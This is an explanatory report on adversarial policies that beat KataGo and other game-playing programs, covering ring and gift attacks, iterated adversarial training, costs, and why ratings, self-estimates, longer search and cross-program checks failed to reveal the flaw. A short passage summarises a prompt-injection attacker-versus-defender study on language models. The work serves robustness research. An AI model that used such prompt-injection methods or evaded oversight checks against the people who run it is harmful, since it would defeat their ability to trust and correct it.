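A program's robustness can be measured as the least compute needed to train an adversary that reaches a given win rate against it. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit. The original cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 97% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. The network's robustness at that win rate is therefore at most 2,223 GPU-days, and it could be far lower. Even without a known attack, an attacker could repeat the victim's whole training and win half the games with the copy. The compute used to train the victim is therefore an upper limit for a 50% win rate and a natural yardstick for attacks. An adversary that wins half its games using only 5% of that compute points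 to a specific weakness.

Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a victim's results improve as it searches more. Extra search helps against any opponent, so the researchers compared the victim's improvement against an adversary with its improvement against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. On the ratings given earlier, the 2022 network gains about 620 points when its search rises from 512 to 4,096 visits, so a copy held at 512 would win fewer than 3% of its games against it. A victim does badly on this measure if it needs much more search to beat an adversary than to beat its own copy.

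### KataGo's own retraining

Wu handwrote a set of positions in which the ring attack was already under way, and 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from one of them. As players online kept finding other kinds of ring, Wu added positions with those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

That is still a small amount. KataGo's training run starts about 14% of its games from unusual positions of many kinds, including the flying dagger sequence. The amount of training data suggests that KataGo played roughly 25 million games between the last network before the ring training and the May 2024 network, so tens of thousands of them began with a ring attack.

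The training targeted the original adversary's attack, and after several hundred million steps that adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the May 2023 network, and its win rate at 4,096 visits rose to 47%. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, contrasts this with the pass attack, which was easy to stop.

KataGo's December 2023 network had received more than three times as much ring training as its May network. Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days, using newer KataGo networks as they came out of the volunteers' training run. The adversary then won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Its group inside the ring was larger than the original adversary's and took nearly the same shape every time, with a distinctive pair of cuts. The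 researchers suspect that KataGo's training had blocked many other versions of the attack and left the adversary with a narrow one.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary to the training, and its win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May 2024 network. The researchers spent 293 GPU-days training an earlier adversary, which had beaten the May 2023 network, against the May 2024 one. The new version won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It builds a larger, oblong ring. *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move and closed the ring itself at move 198, after which it could not save the ring. The adversary captured it at move 233.

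The rise from 47% to 65% to 75% doesn't show that KataGo was getting easier to beat, because the three adversaries had different amounts and kinds of training, and the May 2023 network had a different design from the two later ones. The researchers also stopped training the last adversary while it was still improving, because games against a victim that searches heavily take a lot of computation.

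Kellin Pelrine learned both of the newer ring attacks from game records and used them without computer help against the December 2023 network. The version with the pair of cuts took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He won with a move that threatened to cut off the ring's tail and also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo correctly gave up the tail but then missed its last chance to save the rest. The large ring was much easier, and he won with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

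### The gift attack

Another adversary beat the December 2023 network without capturing rings. Tseng and colleagues wanted it to explore, so they started it from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned to capture them. After about 1,700 GPU-days of further training, it won 91% of its games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones at the wrong moment.

The attack depends on the rule against repetition, which in these experiments forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The simplified example below is on the bottom edge, where X is the adversary and O is KataGo. The adversary's group has one eye elsewhere and cannot escape, so it will die unless it gets a second eye here.

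```
 Before              KataGo plays a      Adversary plays c

 X  X  X  O  O       X  X  X  O  O       X  X  X  O  O
 X  a  O  c  O       X  O  O  c  O       X  a  b  X  O
```

At first KataGo is in no danger. If the adversary plays *a*, KataGo connects its stone at *c* and the group is dead. KataGo could also connect immediately. Instead it plays *a*, which leaves its two stones with a single liberty at *c*. The adversary plays there and captures both.

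The capturing stone has only one liberty, *b*, so KataGo would capture it by playing there. But this would leave one KataGo stone at *b*, with *a* and *c* empty, which is the position before the gift, so the rule forbids the move. KataGo has to play elsewhere, the adversary fills *b*, and *a* becomes the second eye of a group that should have died. To prevent this, KataGo needs a threat elsewhere that the adversary must answer, because the two extra stones would change the board and make the recapture legal.

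In the main example in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 206 it began offering pairs of stones for capture, which was still harmless. After move 263 the adversary had an eye at the top of the board, so offering another pair there would bring the adversary's group back to life. KataGo did this at move 344, made the same mistake on the left side at move 366, and lost by 10.5 points.

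KataGo had trained with this rule, and its inputs mark moves that the rule currently forbids, but here the network has to predict the ban two moves ahead. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence research, Wu reported that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he switched the repetition rule. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised, because the exact form of the rule almost never affects the right move and similar shapes occur fairly often in real games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless.

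Search corrects this mistake more easily than it corrects misjudged rings, because the losing sequence takes only two or three moves. The adversary's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine carried out the attack when KataGo played without search, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. He could still build the right shapes, but KataGo no longer gave up the stones. The researchers think an attacker has to make the area attractive enough for KataGo to play there, but not so attractive that its search examines what happens next. The adversary can strike this balance more precisely than a person can.

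Wu's additions in February 2024 also covered the gift attack. The same adversary then lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The researchers did not retrain the adversary against that network, so the result shows only that KataGo can now beat this particular one.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Very few of KataGo's own training games covered known attacks, and those relied on positions that people had picked by hand. Tseng and colleagues tested whether training more heavily against attacks, over many rounds, would eventually leave none to fix. They started from the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round they trained the network to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved network.

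During the defence half of a round, the network played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves, so a game against the adversary supplied half as much data as a self-play game. The adversary's games therefore made up about 10% of the data:

$$\frac{0.18\times 1}{0.18\times 1 + 0.82\times 2} \approx 0.10$$

The researchers had tried other mixtures, but the network often became clearly weaker at ordinary Go with much more of the adversary's data, and it learned the defence more slowly with much less.

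| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | What the new adversary did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | kept a small living group inside a ring that had an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | built a very large group inside the ring |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | moved a smaller ring towards the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | let KataGo cut a small group off from the adversary's own territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | did the same with a larger ring |
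| 6 | 38 | 304 | changed little |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | added fights over repeated captures, usually two or three |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | usually had one such fight |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | put a diamond of four stones inside the ring |

With 256 visits of search, each retrained network soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it still resisted all the earlier ones. It rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries are very weak players. With almost no search, it stayed vulnerable throughout.

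The adversaries also kept beating earlier networks, and the ninth could beat every network in the series. The fifth, sixth and eighth did badly against the networks they had trained on, probably because they had settled on poor versions of the attack. Some later defence rounds therefore had weak opponents to learn from, so the networks may have had less varied practice than one would expect from nine rounds.

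The ninth adversary tested the final network, and no defence round followed. It won 59% of games against that network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against an opponent using more than 512 visits. It also won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, despite never having played that network before.

The researchers then considered an attacker with no access to the intermediate networks. They took the early version of the cyclic adversary that had also produced the gift attack and trained it directly against the final network. It found another ring attack, this time using bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. It is normally a very secure connection, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner plays in the other.

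The adversary led KataGo to build part of its ring from these joints, while leaving many of the adversary's own stones open to immediate capture. In a game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary surrounded the ring over more than 100 moves and then began threatening to split the joints. KataGo kept reconnecting them, and each reconnection used up liberties. The last one, at move 222, let the adversary capture the whole ring. KataGo could have saved it by capturing any of several loose stones.

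Training this adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train the final network. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and its progress had stalled by then. Another adversary, which begins its games by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

Both attackers examined 600 positions per move and their victim 512, but their wins don't depend on this extra search. When Tseng and colleagues reduced the search to 64 positions per move, these two attackers and the gift adversary won between 55% and 91% of their games. With no search, they still won between 13% and 29%.

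### How much strength the defence cost

The original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the nine-round network when both used 4,096 visits. This corresponds to a modest lead of about 115 Elo points, close to the 107 that Tseng and colleagues estimated. The nine-round network is still far stronger than any human.

The defence may not have caused all of this modest loss of strength. To keep the experiment simple, the researchers trained under a single rule set and turned off several features of KataGo's usual self-play, such as handicap games and varied compensation for White. They did not train a comparison network with the same changes but no adversary. KataGo's official networks also trained on rings, though with far fewer adversarial games, and still grew stronger at ordinary Go.

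### The balance of cost

Across the nine rounds, the attacks used 5,114 GPU-days and the defences 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. The ratio is about 15 to 1 without the ninth attack, which no defence used. The researchers also think they wasted about 420 GPU-days in the fourth round on a stage that the adversary didn't need. Even so, learning to stop a known attack clearly took much less compute than finding a new one.

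KataGo's own ring training probably took even less compute. The run used about 18,400 GPU-days between the last network without ring training and the May 2024 network. If games that began with rings took as much compute as other games, they used between 15 and 55 of those GPU-days.

The next table compares the attacks. "New training" is the computing the researchers used to train each attack, not counting the adversary they started from. "Total cost" includes that earlier training and is a percentage of the computing used to train the victim.

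| Victim | Attacker | New training, GPU-days | Total cost | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | original cyclic | 2,223 | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network | original cyclic | 2,223 | 10% | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 network | retuned cyclic | 1,155 | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network | gift | 1,697 | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 network | cyclic, pair of cuts | 1,098 | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
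| December 2023 network | cyclic, pair of cuts | 1,098 | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 network | cyclic, large ring | 293 | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 network | cyclic, large ring | 293 | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round network | ninth adversary | 1,005 | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine-round network | ninth adversary | 1,005 | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round network | cyclic, bamboo joints | 1,237 | 5% | 512 | 81% |
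| Nine-round network | cyclic, bamboo joints | 1,237 | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine-round network | cyclic, early passes | 211 | 9% | 512 | 91% |
| Nine-round network | cyclic, early passes | 211 | 9% | 4,096 | 5% |

The defended networks were still weak against their most effective attackers by the search-based measure, because they needed more search to beat them than to beat fixed copies of themselves. They did fairly well against the gift and bamboo-joint adversaries, which stopped winning when the networks used a moderate amount of extra search.

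These results seem discouraging. To a person, the ring attacks are all the same trick, and someone who can stop one can almost certainly stop them all. KataGo had tens of thousands of games to learn this from and still lost to a longer ring. None of the defended programs is human-robust, since an ordinary amateur could have avoided the losing mistakes.

Wu's explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* is that "ring" covers an enormous number of different fights. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none. It may be solid or loosely connected, and the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may also be racing to capture a group outside it. Ten independent yes-or-no features of this kind would give 1,024 combinations. Networks learn to handle similar variety in ordinary capturing races because self-play produces so many of them, but what they learn doesn't carry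 over well enough to rings. On this view, each adversary learns to exploit the one or two flaws it happens to find, and its training doesn't push it to find the many others.

But the defences did help. Wu's second set of positions cut an attack's win rate from 65% to 3%, and the nine-round network resisted new attackers at 4,096 visits until their training stalled. An attacker who wanted to beat either program had to train again, and most of the new attacks were less reliable than the original had been against the 2022 network.

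How much this helps depends on whether the attacker or the developers adapt last. An attacker can train against a fixed network for as long as they like. The developers can repair a weakness easily, but only after someone has shown it to them, and the attacker then needs to find just one version of it that the developers missed. Easy repairs would help more if a program could detect an unusual series of losses and retrain while the attacker was still learning. Tseng and colleagues suggested such defences but did not test any.

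The stalled attacks on the nine-round network are also poor evidence that it is safe with heavy search. The ninth adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so winning lines exist at that level of search. Training progress is hard to predict, and the original cyclic adversary also took a long time to start winning against heavy search.

These experiments don't rule out training on attacks as a defense. Only a few in every thousand of KataGo's training games were devoted to rings, and the nine rounds produced only nine adversaries, several of them weak. Since known attacks take little compute to stop, Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection might make a program fully robust. Finding that many attacks would take a lot of compute, so they recommend work on faster attack methods and on training methods that produce more varied opponents from the start.

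An experiment with language models gives some support to the idea of scaling up. *GPT-Red* (2026) alternated between training an automated attacker and training several models to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model processes. The defenders became more robust on tests outside their training, and did better than models trained against other attackers. An attacker trained against a model that did not improve did well mainly against that model. However, the defended Go networks also improved until someone trained a new adversary specifically against them, and these results don't rule out the same outcome for language models.

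### KataGo since 2024

Even the May 2024 network was not KataGo's strongest at the time. A larger type of network had appeared at the start of that month, but Tseng and colleagues left it out because their attack software would have needed substantial changes to run it. According to KataGo's training site, the run adopted a new, much larger network for self-play in April 2026 and began switching to transformers on 25 August. By September the developers reported that training was healthy and fast, although the transformers were probably weaker than they should have been because of training problems that the team was trying to fix.

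Nobody appears to have published an attack trained specifically against any of the 2025 or 2026 networks, so their resistance to a new adversary is unknown. Their ratings don't measure this resistance, because KataGo's two million rating games are all between its own networks. The site mixes many networks in these games to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of them was trained only to beat another.

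KataGo's developers have not declared the problem solved. According to *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained versions, work on blind spots and misjudged positions was continuing through 2025. An entry from April 2025 describes one very small network as possibly even weaker than other Go networks in fights between very large groups. Large rings lead to this kind of fight.

The existing adversaries would make an easy first test of the latest network, since anyone with suitable software could run them against it unchanged. A loss would reveal a serious weakness, but beating them would be little evidence that the network is robust, because the May 2024 network also beat the older adversaries and then lost to one trained for 293 more GPU-days.

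## Whether the weakness is special to Go

Rings of stones exist only in Go, so no program for another game can have exactly KataGo's flaw. But self-play in other games could also produce a strong player that a much weaker one can reliably beat. Researchers have looked for this pattern in simulated robots, chess, poker and several smaller games, and the programs they attacked differed greatly in strength.

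### Robots that fall over

Three years before the KataGo attack, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained adversaries against simulated robots whose policies were fixed. The robots had learned by playing against random earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, and could observe the robots' actions but had no other access to their networks.

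In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker. An ordinary blocker from the same self-play training won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers then made the runner blind to the blocker by replacing the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value.

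| Runner | Ordinary blocker's wins | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Blind to the blocker | 78% | at most 1% |

Blinding the runner made it weaker against the ordinary blocker, as one would expect, but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary must therefore have won by affecting what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. Strange behavior alone doesn't explain these wins, because blockers that moved at random or stayed still won less than 1% of their games.

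*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar effect in simpler tasks, where another agent's position was irrelevant to a robot's goal. The robot should have learned to ignore that position, but its network's weights for those inputs never fell to zero.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a new adversary then won at least as often as the first had. This resembles what later happened with KataGo, except that the new adversary had to physically trip the runner. The retraining therefore seems to have removed the original confusion.

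These results left open whether a very strong program would fail the same way. The victims were far below human level. A small error in movement can also make a robot fall, while a Go program chooses among separate moves and can search ahead. The attack also worked less well in other games. In humanoid sumo wrestling, one victim fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle a kneeling adversary, but adversaries did worse than ordinary opponents against the two other victims. They did worse still when the wrestlers were four-legged robots, whose bodies gave the adversary fewer joint positions to vary.

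Timbers and colleagues beat a much stronger victim, a copy of AlphaZero, but the game was again Go. Wang and colleagues read the 65% win rate at 800 visits from a graph, while the text of Timbers and colleagues' paper gives around 90% after training against gradually increasing search. The paper doesn't describe how the adversary won, so the adversary may have used rings too.

An earlier stage of that experiment compared two copies of AlphaZero that had learned to estimate winning chances in different ways. One beat the other in about 77% of their games. Yet adversaries trained without the gradual increase in search won roughly 40% of games against the stronger copy and 20% against the weaker one. Choosing a program by its head-to-head results alone is therefore risky. However, training with the gradual increase raised the adversaries' win rate so much that the gap between 20% and 40% may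 reflect the quality of the attacks more than differences between the programs.

### Searching for positions instead of opponents

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded Go games and added one stone, or one of each colour, inside settled territory. The added stones could change the winning chances estimated by KataGo with 800 visits by at most 10 percentage points. The attack succeeded if the target program's estimate of those chances was then wrong by at least 50 points, or if the program chose a move that reduced them by at least 50 points.

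The table shows the results against KataGo with up to two added stones, on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself.

| KataGo's visits | Games with a badly wrong estimate | Games with a badly wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

An average game had about 600,000 altered positions, and the game counted as a success if just one of them fooled KataGo. The percentages therefore show that such positions exist, but not how common they are. KataGo is also probably not superhuman at fifty visits.

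The mistakes were often obvious to people. Three amateurs checked 100 examples and quickly recognised 90% of the additions as meaningless. They could identify every wrong move that the networks made without search, but only 70% of those made with search.

Wang and colleagues' objection, that an attacker who can force moves has easier ways to win, applies to this whole design. They also point out that the altered record makes it look as if KataGo has just played a pointless stone, which it would rarely do in a real game. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't steer a program into the positions they found. These failures also seem to have a different cause from the ring failures, because the network relied too heavily on the latest moves. When the researchers averaged its policy with its policy for a reordered record, the success rate with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%.

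They got a similar result in NoGo, a game on a Go board in which captures are illegal and a player without a legal move loses. The network they targeted won all 1,000 games against a simpler search program. Even so, in 10 of 20 self-play games, added stones led it to make a mistake that the simpler program could recognise. This extends the finding beyond Go, but only for a network playing without search on a 9-by-9 board.

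Researchers can also search for bad positions in games with many players. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, looked for losing situations for TiZero, a leading program for a football video game. The method divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups situations by which cell the ball is in. It repeatedly makes small changes to a stored situation and keeps the new version if it increases TiZero's regret, the margin by which a reference player would have done better. This comparison helps exclude situations in which any team would be in trouble. The resulting map shows different weaknesses, including situations that lead TiZero into offside errors. As with the altered Go positions, though, the method sets up the situation itself, so an opponent might not be able to bring it about.

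### Failures without an attacker

Self-play can also leave gaps that nobody has to search for. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim. Players of Nim take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Nim has a simple solution. Write each heap's size in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. With heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, for example:

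```
1 = 0 0 1
2 = 0 1 0
4 = 1 0 0
4 = 1 0 0
3 = 0 1 1
    -----
    2 2 2   all even, so the player to move loses
```

The programs became proficient at Nim only with fewer than 10 heaps. On larger boards, their networks evaluated positions no better than random guessing. Zhou and Riis attribute this to neural networks' difficulty in learning to tell whether a count is odd or even. If one heap is hidden, the others do not show who is winning, whereas most of a Go board usually gives a good idea of the whole position. A partly correct evaluation therefore helps little in Nim, so the programs have nothing to improve on through self-play.

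Zhou and Riis distinguish two kinds of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, while an "expert" finds the best move in every position that can arise. For example, in a game with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by removing both counters from the larger heap, after which every move is forced. A program can become a champion by memorising that one move, without learning to judge any other position.

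KataGo is neither an expert nor a champion by these standards, because the cyclic attack beats it in games that start from an empty board. The Nim programs' weakness was less hidden than KataGo's. They played badly on large boards, which ordinary testing would have revealed.

Chess is a closer comparison, because the programs are extremely strong. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela Chess Zero hadn't found the mate after examining more than a million positions. Its network gave the correct first move a probability of 16.5%, the second highest, so it must have misjudged what came later. According to Zhou and Riis, a conventional chess search would find the mate almost instantly.

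In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected chess puzzles that people can mostly solve but that are hard for strong programs. They trained one network to play as a team of different players, giving most of the players an extra reward for placing their pieces differently from the others. The team solved more puzzles than AlphaZero. In ordinary games, it was also 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero when it could choose which player to use, and its best single player was 30 points stronger.

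So chess programs also have blind spots that people can understand. But the puzzles were chosen because they are hard for programs, and they don't show that a weak opponent could lead a top program into such a position. No chess result is comparable to an amateur giving KataGo nine stones and winning.

### When the attacker can spoil the game

An adversary in Go can hurt its victim only by winning, but in a cooperative game it can also refuse to cooperate, which teaches the victim nothing. Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a game where the victim chooses A or B. The partner has one option that works with A, one that works with B, and a third that makes both players lose a point whatever the victim does. An ordinary adversary always chooses the third option, so the victim can't do better by changing its play.

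Their method, rational policy gradient, allows the adversary only strategies that would be the best reply to some possible partner, which excludes pure sabotage. The adversary can still pick the option that doesn't fit the victim's usual choice, so the victim learns to choose A and B equally often, which guarantees an average of half a point. Each adversary trains to cooperate with a "manipulator", a second program that shapes what the adversary learns so that it exposes the victim's weaknesses. Lauffer and colleagues used the method to find flaws in finished programs and to train more robust ones in several cooperative games. It makes attacks like the one on KataGo possible in settings where the players' interests partly agree, but the programs involved were not superhuman.

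In *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), the attacker has even more power. It removes some of the victim's legal options before the victim chooses, and the victim keeps training while this happens. In the largest of several simplified poker games, the victim's average loss rose from 0.09 to 3.00 per hand, but only to 0.63 when options were removed at random. The attacker had clearly learned which decisions mattered most. But a player who cannot fold or raise at a crucial moment might lose however well it plays, so this experiment measures dependence on certain options more than hidden errors in judgement. The victims were also small programs trained from scratch.

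### Programs designed to be hard to exploit

Poker programs have to be designed for the worst case, because a predictable player gives away information about hidden cards. Many use counterfactual regret minimisation. At each decision, the program keeps a running total of how much better each option would have done than its actual play. It then chooses among the options with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If the totals are 3, 1 and −2, it chooses the first option 75% of the time, the second 25% and the third never. As in fictitious play, the average strategy over the run approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

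This method works extremely well when the game is small enough. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the bet sizes are fixed, has about 10^14 decision points, few enough that researchers can compute a strategy's worst case exactly. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a version of the method to find a strategy that even a perfect opponent could beat by less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. The clearest contrast with KataGo is that no adversary, however long it trains, can find a serious weakness in that strategy.

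No-limit hold'em has about 10^160 decision points, so programs have to simplify or approximate it. Timbers and colleagues attacked a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong no-limit program from 2016 built with the same family of methods. They compared their results with those of local best response, an older attack that looks only a short way ahead and uses poker-specific rules.

| Attack on Slumbot | Winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind |
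|---|---|
| Older attack, only folding or calling | 522 |
| Older attack, 56 bet sizes | 763 |
| Timbers and colleagues' trained adversary | 1,259 |
| Older attack, 56 bet sizes, passive in the first two rounds | 3,763 |
| Older attack, few bet sizes, passive in the first two rounds | 4,020 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 on this scale, and Slumbot lost more than five times as much to the best attack. A program that aims for an equilibrium can therefore still be exploited if its approximation is poor. The older attack's results also varied enormously with its settings, so although it failed to exploit DeepStack, a program that beat professional players in 2016, an attack with better settings or more training might have succeeded.

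Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, is also far too large to solve exactly. DeepMind's DeepNash learned it with a form of self-play designed to settle at an equilibrium instead of cycling, and in 2022 it reached the top three on a major online platform. Like KataGo's rating, that ranking reflects average results against the opponents DeepNash played, so it doesn't show how well a player trained only to beat DeepNash could do.

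Another approach is to train against a population of players. In one common method, each new player learns to beat a mixture of all the earlier ones and then joins them. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper and then scissors. The best mixture then uses all three equally, and no new player can beat it on average. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, also trained "exploiters" to find weaknesses in its main players, so its training included something like the attack on KataGo.

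We have little evidence on how much a population would help in Go. The nine rounds of attack and defence were a small step in this direction but were not enough. In chess, Zahavy and colleagues found that more elaborate ways of choosing opponents did not work substantially better than self-play or the population method just described. They suggest that chess may be so transitive that variety matters little. But they judged the methods by puzzles and playing strength, and KataGo's playing strength did not reveal its problem with rings.

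No published attack on DeepStack, DeepNash or AlphaStar seems to match the effort that went into beating KataGo. One reason is that anyone with enough computing power can play millions of games against KataGo's published networks, while outsiders have had no comparable access to the full-strength versions of the other three. The apparent robustness of those three systems may partly reflect how little anyone has been able to test them.

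## Which ordinary checks missed the weakness, and what found it

KataGo's networks were public long before anyone trained an adversary against them, so outsiders could check the program in ordinary ways. Someone deciding in 2022 how far to trust its moves could have drawn on at least six kinds of evidence, all of which would have been reassuring.

| Evidence | What an overseer would have found | What it left out |
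|---|---|---|
| Record of wins | a rating far above any human's | opponents hardly ever attacked large rings |
| Three years of public use | a few faults, mostly repaired | nobody is known to have used the ring attack |
| KataGo's own estimate | often above 99% | it stays there until just before the capture |
| Longer search | usually the same move or a better one | the adversary still wins most games at ten million visits |
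| Other strong programs | broad agreement with KataGo | they misjudge rings too |
| Tests after a repair | no more losses to the old attack | a new attack succeeds |

Comparing ratings would also have misled the overseer about the adversary. When Wang and colleagues let the public play it on the KGS server, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Anyone who compared that rank with KataGo's would have expected it to lose every game. Similarly, the transformer program that Tseng and colleagues built later rose to ninth place on KGS over 1,000 ranked games, mostly against people and usually giving them handicap stones, but Pelrine beat the same version with a ring attack.

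More rigorous tests might also have missed the flaw, because it's easiest to check a program's play thoroughly on a small board. David Wu, for example, considers the 8-by-8 game tentatively solved. But the cyclic adversary beats the 2022 network only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, where it manages to set up a ring.

Public use revealed some faults. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, and anyone could play a fixed bot repeatedly to look for habits to exploit. People knew that Go programs misread ladders and made mistakes in the flying dagger opening. Programs also occasionally missed that a very large group was one move from capture, in positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly. KataGo's developers dealt with these problems by hand, adding ladders and liberty counts to the network's inputs and adding opening positions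 to its training. Some of those large groups may have been rings, but Wang and colleagues learned of the general weakness only from their adversary.

People had little reason to look further. The ring attack starts with moves that leave the attacker far behind, which players who want to win normally avoid. The passing flaw was even harder to notice because it doesn't hurt KataGo under human scoring. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that someone might have found and fixed the passing flaw much earlier if people had been able to win with it.

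KataGo's estimate of its own chances of winning would have been a poor warning sign. Such estimates can be accurate on average over ordinary games and still be badly wrong in the few that contain a threatened ring. In some lost games the estimate swings wildly before it shows a loss, but by then it may be too late to act. In one of Pelrine's wins against JBXKata005, the program could no longer save its ring by move 189, but it resigned only at move 237, after he had captured the ring.

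Longer search was probably the most useful of the six. A few dozen visits correct the passing mistake, so an overseer who compared KataGo's choices with and without search in those positions would have noticed a difference. Longer search worked less well for rings. In the ten losing positions that Pelrine tested, searching about 30 times as long corrected only half the mistakes. In the other half, an overseer could easily have taken KataGo's unchanged output as confirmation.

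Comparing several programs' evaluations would not have been a strong check, because KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all misjudge rings. The programs had similar networks and had all learned from self-play, so their errors were not independent. If four programs each misjudged 1% of positions independently, all four would be wrong together in only one position in 100 million. But these programs' agreement about a ring is little more evidence than one program's evaluation.

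Retesting a repaired network with the old attack also missed the weakness. After KataGo had trained on ring positions for five months, the original cyclic adversary won none of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won almost half its games against the same network, even though the network now had more search. Over the same training, its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%. An adversary therefore tests a network only for the mistakes it has learned to provoke.

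The adversary that uses the gift attack wins no games against the 2022 network, even when that network searches only four positions per move. But when Tseng and colleagues told Wu about the attack, he found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions it produces. The flaw had probably been there for some time, and this adversary hadn't learned to steer the older networks into it.

### Why more test games would not have helped

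Suppose a tester watches 1,000 ordinary games and sees no serious blunder. If such blunders occur in a share $p$ of these games, and the games are independent, the chance of seeing none is

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

This probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. For $N$ games without a failure, the 95% upper limit is roughly $3/N$.

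The calculation is correct, but it covers only games of the kind the tester watched. The cyclic adversary wins 97% of its games against the same program. To see how both figures can be true, let $q$ be the share of games in which some triggering situation arises, and let $f$ be the chance that the program then fails. The overall failure rate is

$$q \times f$$

Ordinary testing measures only the product of two probabilities: the chance $q$ that a trigger arises in a game, and the chance that the program fails when it does. Suppose a trigger arises once in a million ordinary games and makes the program fail 97% of the time. The program will fail about once in a million games. An opponent who can create the trigger in every game raises $q$ to 1, and the failure rate becomes 97% although the program hasn't changed.

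With the same invented frequency, the chance that 10,000 test games contain even one trigger is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

A tester would need about three million games to have a 95% chance of including one.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often threatened rings arise in KataGo's self-play. Wu's estimate of less than 0.1% is for natural games, but in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* he gave indirect evidence that rings were also rare in training. Once a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games started from ring positions, the network's evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Wu inferred that ring positions had previously been much rarer than a few tenths of a percent, too rare for the network to learn from.

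If the true figure were as high as 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 games would contain about ten threatened rings, so the one-in-a-million illustration may be too pessimistic about rings. But a tester could still easily miss the problem. An opponent that misjudges rings in the same way may not attack one, and KataGo may save it with a move it plays for some other reason. In a match between equal programs, each side loses about 5,000 of 10,000 games, so a few extra losses would not noticeably change the score. The tester would have to study how the program lost.

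A tester could probably have made better use of the same games by searching the records for those in which a program's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost. An amateur comparing a handful of these might have seen what they had in common. This would have worked only if an opponent had captured a ring in some of the recorded games.

### How the flaw came to light

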